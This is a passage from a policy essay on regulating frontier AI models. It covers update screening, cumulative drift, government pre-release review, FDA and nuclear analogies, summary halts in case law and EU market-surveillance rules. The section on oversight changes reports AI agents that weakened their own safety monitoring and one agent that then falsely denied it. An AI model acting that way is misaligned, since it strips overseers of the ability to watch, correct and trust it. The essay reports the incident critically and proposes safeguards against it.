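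The eighth question is especially useful for AI. A developer could make an update look safe by replacing a hard test with an easier one, and under this rule the new test would itself need approval. An AI version of the whole list might be shorter:

- Could the change make a known kind of harm more likely or more serious?
- Could it cause a new kind of failure?
- Does it weaken a safeguard that the release decision relied on?
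- Does it alter the tests that showed the model to be safe?

An engineer at xAI could have answered these in ten minutes before changing what Grok was told about offending people.

The four questions work less well for new weights. An engineer who replaces a valve knows which pipes it serves, but nobody can read changed weights and list the behaviours they will affect. OpenAI's staff might honestly have answered no to all four questions in April 2025. A developer needs test results before it can answer them for new weights.

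The nuclear rule has also failed in the nuclear industry. Southern California Edison relied on it to install steam generators of a new design at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011 without asking the regulator to approve the design as a whole. In January 2012 a tube in one of the generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes. The plant never reopened. The Commission's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's own inspectors had missed opportunities to question Edison's evaluation. A full review might also have missed the design error, because the error was in the manufacturer's calculations. But the case shows how a company with a large project under way can persuade itself to classify a major change as minor.

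### Many small changes

Even if every screening decision is correct, small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer repeats its full assessment whenever a model's success rate on some dangerous task rises by 5 percentage points from the previous version. Ten updates that each add 4 points would take the rate from 10% to 50% without triggering a full assessment. If the developer instead compares each update with the last fully assessed version, the second update triggers a new assessment.

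Comparing each update with a fixed version also makes gradual change easier to measure. On a test with 400 tasks, chance typically shifts the difference between two versions by about 3 points. A real increase of 1 point per update would be too small to detect from one version to the next, but after ten updates the 10-point total would be large enough to detect.

Google's framework uses the fixed comparison, and the company also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's trigger is weaker because it compares a new model with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed. The document that accompanies an ordinary release can count as an analysis, so the baseline can rise a little with each release. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a cumulative trigger, which required the company to repeat its comprehensive assessment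 after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training) or "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". The current policy relies on the regular risk reports instead.

The nuclear industry has the same weakness. Under guidance the Commission has endorsed, an increase in the radiation dose expected from an accident can count as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the remaining gap to the regulatory limit. Seven such increases could use up about 52% of the original gap (1 − 0.9⁷). A separate ceiling on the total dose acts as a cumulative threshold and stops the increases from continuing indefinitely.

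A threshold detects drift only in what the developer measures, and in April 2025 OpenAI was not measuring flattery before launches. Small changes can also interact, and twenty changes make 190 pairs, far too many to test separately. A periodic full review avoids this problem by testing the model with all its changes in place, and the reviewers can look for faults that nobody thought of earlier.

Such a review is fairly cheap because the model can stay in service during it. On the cost figures assumed earlier for a routine update, one full review after 50 updates would cost about $900 per update. Full review of each update would have avoided $2,000 of expected harm per update, so the periodic review is worthwhile if it prevents at least 45% of that harm. How much it prevents depends on how soon it takes place. With a review every six months, the next review comes an average of three months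 after a fault that appears at a random time.

More frequent reviews can be worse if they are rushed. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A better compromise might be to review every six months, and earlier whenever the cumulative threshold is reached.

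Random audits should discourage developers from regularly classing significant changes as minor, though they would usually miss a single lapse. If a developer passes off 20 significant changes a year as minor, and an auditor examines a random tenth of all changes classed as minor, the chance of catching at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Each small change looks harmless alone, so audits do little about drift unless the auditor compares the sampled version with the last one that had a full review. Anthropic already commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. That review does not cover whether Anthropic's judgments were right, and adding a random sample of changes it classed as minor would be a modest extension.

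### Changes to oversight

Developers can review ordinary updates lightly because monitoring reveals most serious faults and staff can then reverse the updates that caused them. A change that weakens monitoring removes this protection. The faulty update in the earlier example, which the developer removed after two days, would have done $3 million of harm if nobody had noticed it for 30 days.

Such a change may not seem important to whoever makes it. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the behavior could be a "benign" excess of persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

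The tier of procedure should depend on what a change affects. The instructions were routine, so both changes would have gone through as ordinary work if the tier had depended on how someone described the task. That matters more for choosing the tier than the agents' motives do. A developer can list and lock the settings that control its monitoring, so that no agent or employee can change them without approval from someone outside the task. The false denial is also a reason to keep the record of changes where agents cannot edit it, and not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

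Engineers repair and improve monitoring systems all the time, so putting every change in Tier 3 would be excessive. They could screen changes, as nuclear operators do, by asking whether a change could cause the monitors to record less, fewer people to receive the alerts or the model to take longer to stop. If the answer is clearly no, the change can stay in Tier 1. If it is uncertain, the developer can run the old and new monitors side by side for a week and check that the new one catches everything the old one does. A change that would make the monitors miss more belongs in Tier 3, even if it is a single line of code.

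## Review before a new frontier model is released

Releasing a frontier model is a Tier 3 decision, so it should include independent tests, written findings and an appeal to an outside body. As of December 2026, American developers get much less. The government asks to test the most capable models before release but keeps its criteria secret, and the order behind the reviews gives developers no way to challenge the result.

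### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, officials measure models' hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences.

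The 30 days come before this early-access release, so the public may wait longer than that. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order defines covered models by hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that was poor at breaking into computers but good at helping someone make a pathogen. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials took 60 days or refused to explain themselves.

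The details are in a framework that the White House says it finished on August 1. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations had asked the administration to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme.

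On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute makes secret, and privileged internal documents. Courts don't usually let an agency use the privilege for internal deliberations to hide rules it applies, but proper classification would be enough to keep the document secret.

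Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, since publishing a hacking test would help both attackers and developers who want to train for it. Hiding the number of days, the form of the decision or the route for complaints is much harder to justify. The secrecy is also uneven. Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules while the government left most open-source developers out of the preview.

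### GPT-5.6 and the September accord

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through government review before the framework existed. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

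The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models two weeks earlier. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it would have known what had just happened to its rival. The government published no findings about GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot judge whether the limited launch prevented any harm.

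In September six companies signed an accord with the White House on their internal controls. It calls for monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, outside evaluation, and a board-level committee to review progress. The government announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

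Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to each form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

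Outside auditors could still help. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An auditor with access to the testing records could take such a warning to the board. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the announced commitments do not require an audit before release.

The three arrangements compare as follows:

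| | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A developer can ask whether its model qualifies | Officials made their request before the launch | Companies know the dates for setting up controls |
| Criteria | A classified threshold for hacking ability | None published | Each company's standards, due by January 31 |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access, with no stated result when they end | None published | Dates for hiring an auditor, none for finishing an audit |
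| Reasons | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | None published | Progress reports to a board committee |
| Appeal | None | None announced | None announced, and no official rules on a release |

The unpublished framework may fill some of the gaps in the first column, but developers outside the preview can't rely on its commitments until they can read it.

### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. De Mooy would judge the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions:

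1. **What makes a model covered?** A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need review.
2. **How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out?** There should be a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model.
3. **Who gets early access, and by what criteria?** Researchers and small firms need published rules because they lack the standing to negotiate.
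4. **What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** It should get the evidence and reasoning in writing, with narrow cuts for national security, and an appeal to another government authority.
5. **What will the public learn, and when?** At a minimum, officials should publish yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and announce restrictions promptly.

De Mooy cites export controls on encryption as a precedent for publishing the threshold for review. The government published the key lengths that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI equivalent might list the kinds of automated hacking that trigger a review. This is a good answer to the claim that security requires a secret threshold, though hacking ability is harder to specify than key length. A developer might also tune its model to score just under a published limit, so officials would need the power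 to review models that scored slightly below it.

De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of a fixed set of decisions, with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Officials then could not leave a developer waiting on an informal request, which is roughly what happened with GPT-5.6.

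### When time runs out

Under release by default, an official who wants to keep a model off the market has to find a law that allows it and explain why that law applies. This is already the formal rule, since the order requires no licence and a developer that hears nothing may go ahead. The GPT-5.6 case suggests that in practice a developer will wait for approval.

The case for refusal by default is that the developer holds the evidence and knows which tests it ran and which it skipped. If release follows automatically after 30 days, a developer gains little by handing over a worrying result, or by running a test that might produce one. Officials would then have to prove a danger using evidence that only the developer could have collected.

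In the earlier example of a frontier release, an unsound model did $5 billion of harm, and stopping a sound one lost $500 million. If officials had to make a final choice between releasing and refusing, release would be better if the chance that the model was unsound were below about 9%. A complete set of good results might put that chance at 5%, but a set with no biological tests could easily leave it above 9%, where refusing would be better.

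A refusal for missing evidence also need not be permanent. In the same example, a 30-day delay costs $30 million, so waiting that long for a missing test is worthwhile if the test has more than a 0.6% chance of exposing a flaw that would do $5 billion of harm. A serious test of a new capability should easily exceed that threshold.

The same calculation supports De Mooy's position once the evidence is complete. If officials have had every result for 30 days and found nothing, another 30 days is just as burdensome and will probably reveal less.

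The better default depends on whether the developer or the regulator is late. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to accept it if not. An AI regulator could publish the list of tests it requires and tell a developer within a few days whether anything is missing. The 30-day review period would start only when the file was complete. A model would stay off the market until its developer supplied the required evidence, but officials could not restart the clock by asking new questions. If staff still disagreed on the last day, the senior official named in Tier 3 would have a few days to decide. If that official did not decide in time, the model could be released.

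### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines may also make reviewers careless. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA, which began collecting fees from drug companies in 1992 and in return agreed to decide most applications within fixed times. The first targets were six months for priority drugs and twelve for the rest. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses its target, but Congress must renew the fees every five years, so the agency has good reason to decide on time.

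Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared new drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with new drugs that it approved at other times. They first showed that approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks before the deadlines. They then counted later safety problems in the two groups:

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
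|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The interval is wide because withdrawals are rare: on the same assumption, it runs from under 3% to about 36%.

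FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they no longer found the association after correcting them. Carpenter and his co-authors made their own corrections and still found more safety problems among the deadline approvals. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues repeated the analysis with richer data and found the same pattern. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

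The pattern is probably real, but its cause is less certain. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and reviewers may take longest over drugs that would have caused problems anyway, so some of the difference could come from the drugs rather than the rush. The 5.5 figure is best treated as a warning, not as an estimate to apply to AI.

The warning does apply to a 30-day review, especially if release is the default. An FDA reviewer who needs another week can miss a target, but an AI reviewer would lose the chance to stop the model's release. Requiring the most important tests by day 15 would leave time to discuss a bad result. The rules could also let officials extend a review once, for a fixed period and with published reasons. Counting later incidents among models approved on the last day would be sensible too, but with perhaps a dozen covered models a year, the count would take many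 years to become useful.

### Where drug approval is a poor model

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a scheme in which a company must run certain experiments and the government decides, at least partly on the results, whether to license the product. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

The product is hard to define. An approved pill has a fixed formula, but a developer keeps updating a model after the review, and each version may behave differently.

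The harms from releasing a frontier model are very uncertain. A drug trial can count heart attacks among patients who took the drug and patients who did not, but nobody can run such a trial for a model that might help with a catastrophic attack once in ten years.

An AI system that copies itself or attacks other computers can harm people who never used it, whereas a bad reaction to a drug harms the patient who took it. A regulator therefore learns less about the total harm from testing an AI system on willing users than from testing a drug that way.

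Finally, a review of the model one company trains may not reveal what the combined system can do after a second company connects the model to customers' files and a third runs it beside other companies' agents. De Mooy raises a similar problem and would eventually extend review to whole systems of models and tools.

These points are mainly reasons not to treat one approval as permanent proof of safety. A month of testing before release can still reveal that a model writes working attack code, even if it cannot establish whether every later use is safe. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect better evaluation methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of the difficulties. In the meantime, a regulator can approve a model with a stated set of tools and safeguards, and make a new decision if either changes materially.

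### The critics' case

Critics of such review can point to drug regulation, where delay has also killed people. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals after 1992 saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on extreme assumptions, the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of about 56,000 years. If the same is true of AI, a month's wait for a model that finds software flaws or helps design medicines could do far more harm than a rare bad release.

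The second danger is that officials could use the review for political ends. An official who can hold back a product worth billions of dollars has great leverage over its developer. The Center for American Progress describes how an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a rival's. An administration could also demand changes to what a model says about politics. The developer would have strong reasons to comply quietly, so outsiders might never find out.

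The third objection is that requiring a licence to publish is a form of censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that such a board must bear the burden of proof, restrain a film only briefly, and get a prompt ruling from a court. A federal appeals panel applied these rules to software in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the panel held that the government could not require a licence that officials had unlimited discretion to refuse. The opinion is not binding because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights could still make much the same argument.

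Together, these arguments make a strong case against open-ended review by officials who answer to the White House, but a weaker case against a short review with published rules.

The drug figures on delay reflect more than deadlines, because the 1992 law also paid for more reviewers. They show the value of a faster and better-staffed agency, not of having no review. The worst plausible AI failures would also do much more harm than a withdrawn drug, which harms a limited number of patients. Much of the testing can happen before a developer is ready to release a model, since the order lets developers approach the government while the model is still under development.

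Officials restricted GPT-5.6 without any formal power to approve releases, and they could still make the same kind of request by telephone if formal review were removed. Requiring officials to decide by a known date and give reasons would take away some of their leverage, because they could no longer threaten to withhold a decision. It would not protect a company from an official willing to invent reasons, so the Center for American Progress also wants access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

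The speech objection depends on what the government is reviewing. A test of whether a model can hack into a bank has little to do with the ideas the model expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme did not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. But the Court still required effective judicial review and adequate standards to guide the official. A compulsory scheme with a secret threshold and no appeal would have trouble meeting even these lower requirements. The government's best answer today is that its scheme is voluntary, but that answer gets weaker each time the government pressures a developer to take part.

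To balance speed and protection, Mark and Scher would exempt AI licensing from ordinary administrative procedure but require prompt decisions and keep court review. Ordinary procedure can mean a period of public comment before an agency changes its rules, or a formal hearing before it decides a contested case. Either could outlast the model under review. A regulator that discovers a new test for dangerous behaviour should not have to wait until the following year to use it.

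The two protections they keep are close to those in *Freedman*, and they matter more to a developer than most of the procedures that would be removed. Their proposal would work best with a duty to give written reasons, since a court that receives only a one-word refusal has little to review. Exempting individual licensing decisions would also be safer than exempting the general criteria. The regulator could start using a new test immediately and take public comments afterwards, which would give small developers and the public some say without delaying a release.

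### Three bills in Congress

None of this can become binding without legislation. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what they require before a release.

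| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Sara Jacobs |
| Stage | Introduced, then revised | Announced December 3 | Outline published November 19 |
| Main check on a new model | Developer's risk framework and independent audit | Government approval before release | Safety framework, with government evaluators inside the company |
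| If a developer gives no cause for alarm | It can release the model | It still needs approval | It can release the model |

The FRONTIER Act has the most predictable coverage. As first introduced, it based its requirements on a developer's size and spending on AI research, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. A company can look up its own spending, so this criterion answers De Mooy's first question better than a classified test does. But it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves a developer less sure what would lead the government to block its model.

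Schiff announced the MONITOR Act as a way to oversee "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", in a release carried by Targeted News Service. A firm deadline, written reasons and a quick appeal matter more under this bill than under the others because it requires approval. It also deals most directly with a developer that withholds evidence, because an incomplete application would not get approval.

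The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises "strong government oversight and due process", and the bill's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. Putting evaluators inside companies could shorten the final review considerably, because they would already know the model. They might also grow too close to company staff, so someone else should make the decision. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer, and several generations of models could come out in that time.

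Mandatory testing, with a power to block release, seems the safest of the three approaches to start with, because a backlog at the regulator would not automatically stop every release. Requiring approval makes more sense for publishing model weights.

### Whether the government has enough evaluators

All of these schemes need people who can test a frontier model properly in a few weeks. If a full review costs $5 million, as assumed earlier, the entire $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would pay for three a year, or somewhat more if developers paid part of the cost.

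A rough staffing estimate leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose that developers submit 12 covered models a year and each review lasts 30 days. An average of one review would be under way at a time, but because submissions would arrive unevenly, there would be two or more about a quarter of the time. Three teams would be enough for most of the year, though about one model a year would arrive while all three were busy. The real peaks would probably be worse, because companies tend to answer a rival's release with one of their own. If each team has 15 people and each person costs $300,000 a year, the three teams would cost $13.5 million, leaving the center $1.5 million for computing, management and its other work.

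The center may not have to do this alone. The executive order gives the main decision to the NSA's director, and the NSA has far more resources and experience with hacking tools. But its strength is in cybersecurity, and a wider review would also need biologists and people who study how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. The public also has no good way to check the government's capacity. A few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

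Other governments' evaluators could share the work. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions about the framework, including whether it allows developers to share models with those evaluators. The companies' new auditors might take over routine checks, as long as the government repeated a sample of them.

The FDA's solution was to charge the companies. A fee of $2 million for each of the 12 models would raise $24 million a year, more than the center's present budget. Each fee would equal the cost to a developer of two days of delay in the earlier example. A developer should pay the same fee whether or not its model is approved, so that the center has no financial reason to approve it. Hiring and training would still take time. Until the center has the staff, it would do better to review the few most capable models thoroughly than to promise 30-day reviews of all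 12.

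## When a halt may come before a hearing

Even a careful review before release will miss some dangers that appear only once people are using the model. High stakes usually call for more procedure, but if a model is already doing harm, each day of a hearing adds to it. An official may then need to act first and hold the hearing afterwards, which lawyers call summary action. The high stakes are still a reason to make the later hearing thorough. American courts have allowed summary action for more than a century, and their decisions show what must accompany it.

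### From rotten poultry to a suspended policeman

In October 1906, health inspectors went to a cold-storage company's warehouse in Chicago and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food immediately. According to the company, when it refused to hand over the barrels, the city stopped all goods from entering or leaving the warehouse, which held about $2 million worth. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in storage, and that destroying it would destroy the evidence that it was sound.

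In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let city inspectors seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. The Court reasoned that if a hearing had to come first, someone would have to guard the poultry in the meantime, which would cost money and might not work. The owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, and they would lose unless they convinced a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. But the Court called the city's closure of the whole warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible".

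That lawsuit would help an owner much less today, because officials have broad immunity from damages and the federal government generally does not pay for mistaken uses of discretion. A developer that successfully challenged a wrongful halt could get its model back, but probably not its lost revenue.

The danger was much smaller in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), which concerned Nutrilite, a harmless mixture of alfalfa, watercress, parsley, vitamins and minerals. An early version of the sales booklet claimed that the product had cured or greatly helped ailments such as asthma and deafness. Officials decided that later versions were probably misleading too, and the government seized shipments eleven times in four months. The distributor wanted a hearing before the government could make more than one seizure. The Court held that a trial afterwards was enough, since only property was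 at stake, and the distributor could have all the cases tried together.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented, complaining that the majority did not deal with the trial court's findings. That court had found that the government brought so many cases to harass the company, and intended the publicity to hurt the business before any trial. Officials had also known about the product for years. These findings illustrate how officials can use summary action as punishment.

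The next case was about the timing of the later hearing. In June 1976 a racehorse called Be Alert finished second at a track in New York State, and a urine test found a drug in its system. The trainer, John Barchi, said he was innocent and passed two lie-detector tests, but the racing board still suspended his licence for 15 days.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York's racing board could suspend John Barchi, a horse trainer, before giving him a hearing. An expert's test result was reliable enough for a temporary measure, and investigators had already heard Barchi's side. But the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because state law set no date for the later hearing and then gave the board up to 30 days to decide, twice the length of the suspension. Barchi could easily have served his whole punishment before the board had to prove anything, and the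 state offered no reason for the delay.

The Court accepted a much longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). A grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the agency suspended him the following month. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and to a decision within another 60. The Court considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed the time and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. It unanimously held that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable, mainly because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. The Court also thought that haste could hurt Mallen, since an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in place.

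In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), state police arrested a university policeman in August 1992 and charged him with a drug felony. The university immediately suspended him without pay. The Court applied the *Mathews* factors and held that he had no right to a hearing before the suspension, because the arrest and the charge showed that the university had reasonable grounds to suspend him. The criminal case ended on September 1, but he remained suspended and the university did not hear his side until September 18, 17 days after the charge that had justified skipping the hearing was gone. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether he had received a hearing soon enough.

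### Urgency, a reliable check and a prompt hearing

Read together, the cases allow officials to halt first if three conditions hold:

- serious harm could occur before a hearing ends
- some reliable check has already shown that the action is not baseless
- a prompt hearing follows

The courts have enforced the first condition loosely. Neither the stored poultry nor the vitamins would have hurt many people during a two-week hearing, but the Court left the question of urgency largely to legislators. That may be sensible for judges, who know little about food safety, but it is a poor guide for designing a procedure, because an official who never has to show urgency can use the fast route for everything.

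The checks varied in quality. In Chicago the inspectors relied on their own judgment, while Mallen's suspension rested on a decision by people outside the FDIC. For an AI model, a good check would be to have a second evaluator, from outside the office that wants the halt, reproduce the dangerous behaviour. This might take only a few hours if the concern is a working method for getting past the model's safeguards. A tip from a rival company would not be enough by itself.

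How soon the hearing must follow depends on the quality of the check. A single laboratory's result is more like Barchi's urine test than Mallen's indictment, so a halt based on it needs a hearing within days. The U.S. Supreme Court similarly held in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) that a school may remove a dangerous pupil at once but must hold the hearing "as soon as practicable".

### The halting threshold

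The cases do not say how likely the danger has to be. Suppose a hearing takes T days. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, H the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model in use, after subtracting any good it does, and C the daily cost of taking a safe model offline. Waiting for the hearing causes an expected loss of q × H × T, and halting first causes an expected loss of (1 − q) × C × T. The number of days cancels out, so halting first is better when

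q > C / (H + C)

If waiting costs $20 million a day when the danger is real, and halting costs $5 million a day when it is not, halting before a hearing has the lower expected cost when the probability of danger is above 5 / (20 + 5), or 20%.

An official who follows this rule will often halt safe models. If the official halts every model with a 25% chance of being dangerous, three out of four halts will be mistaken, and the policy will still do more good than harm. A mistaken halt is therefore weak evidence that an official acted badly. The threshold for halting depends heavily on the assumed harm. If a dangerous model did only $1 million of harm a day, the threshold would be 83%.

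New evidence can quickly move a case across the threshold. Suppose the official initially puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 10%, and an evaluator runs a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A positive result raises the probability to 50%, and the official should halt the model. A weaker test, which detects 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, would raise it to only 18%, just short of the threshold.

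Evidence can also end a halt. Suppose the probability that the developer's model is dangerous is 50%, and the model then passes a further test that 80% of safe models pass but only 10% of dangerous ones do. The probability falls to about 11%, and the official should lift the halt that day, even if the hearing is still two weeks away.

A full halt is often not the best choice even above 20%. Suppose the developer can switch off only the model's ability to run commands on a computer. This prevents 80% of the harm from a dangerous model, and it costs the users of a safe one a fifth as much as a full halt. The expected daily losses are then:

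| Probability that the danger is real | Leave the model on | Switch off one feature | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.6 million | $1.1 million | $4.9 million |
| 20% | $4.0 million | $1.6 million | $4.0 million |
| 60% | $12.0 million | $2.8 million | $2.0 million |

The partial restriction is best for any probability between about 6% and 50%. So if a partial restriction is available, an official can act on weaker evidence but needs much stronger evidence for a full halt. This assumes that the restriction works. If attackers can easily get around it, the official must choose between a full halt and no action.

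The calculation so far also assumes that a hearing takes equally long whether it comes before or after the halt. In practice the later hearing may be much slower, because the official has already dealt with the danger and has less reason to hurry. Suppose a hearing held beforehand would take 10 days:

| Length of the halt before the hearing ends | Halt first if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
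| 10 days | 20% |
| 30 days | 43% |
| 90 days | 69% |

A mistaken 90-day halt costs $450 million, while waiting 10 days to halt a dangerous model costs $200 million. An official who can't promise a quick hearing therefore needs much better evidence before acting, enough to be at least 69% sure that the model is dangerous. The true threshold may be even higher, since a long halt also loses some customers for good. A grand jury's indictment might well meet the 69% threshold, but a single unconfirmed test result probably would not.

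### The right to respond in European law

Under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers how national authorities police products, an authority must normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before making an order. The authority may act first if the matter is too urgent for this, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the product rules protect. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. Every order must state its exact grounds, and the authority must tell the company what remedies it has and when they expire.

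Ten working days is two weeks, long enough for the dangerous model in the example to do $280 million of harm, so the exception for urgency would matter a lot in AI cases. It covers the first and third conditions from the American cases reasonably well, but "promptly" has no fixed time limit, and the authority that made the order also reviews it. A company that wants an independent decision has to use whatever remedies its country's law provides.

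Other parts of the regulation limit what an authority may order. Article 19 provides for withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk when no other effective means would remove the risk (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024). The authority must assess the nature and likelihood of the hazard. Article 16 lists milder measures, such as warnings or conditions on sale.

Under Article 27, customs officers who hold a suspicious product at the border must release it after four working days if the other import formalities are complete and the market authority hasn't asked them to keep holding it. An AI halt could also lapse by default, but extending it would need to require more than a request from the authority, which is all the customs rule requires.

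The EU's AI Act builds on these rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that finds an AI system in breach of the Act can order its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Article 18 applies to these orders, so in an ordinary case the operator may have two weeks to respond and another three to comply. If the operator does not comply, the authority can impose a provisional ban. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system broke one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, although the operator keeps its Article 18 rights. The version of *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the date these powers took effect.

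The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows it to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is made, but does not have to.

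Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. The article does not set this condition for requests to withdraw the model, even though withdrawal is the most drastic measure. A withdrawal request only has to be necessary and appropriate, which is a vaguer test, though the general EU requirement of proportionality still applies.

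The Commission can check a model reliably. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code, according to its implementing regulation on EUR-Lex. Providers also have the right to respond, because Article 94 extends Article 18 to them with any necessary adjustments, as reproduced in *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* by the compliance company Prighter.

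### The American export-control exemption

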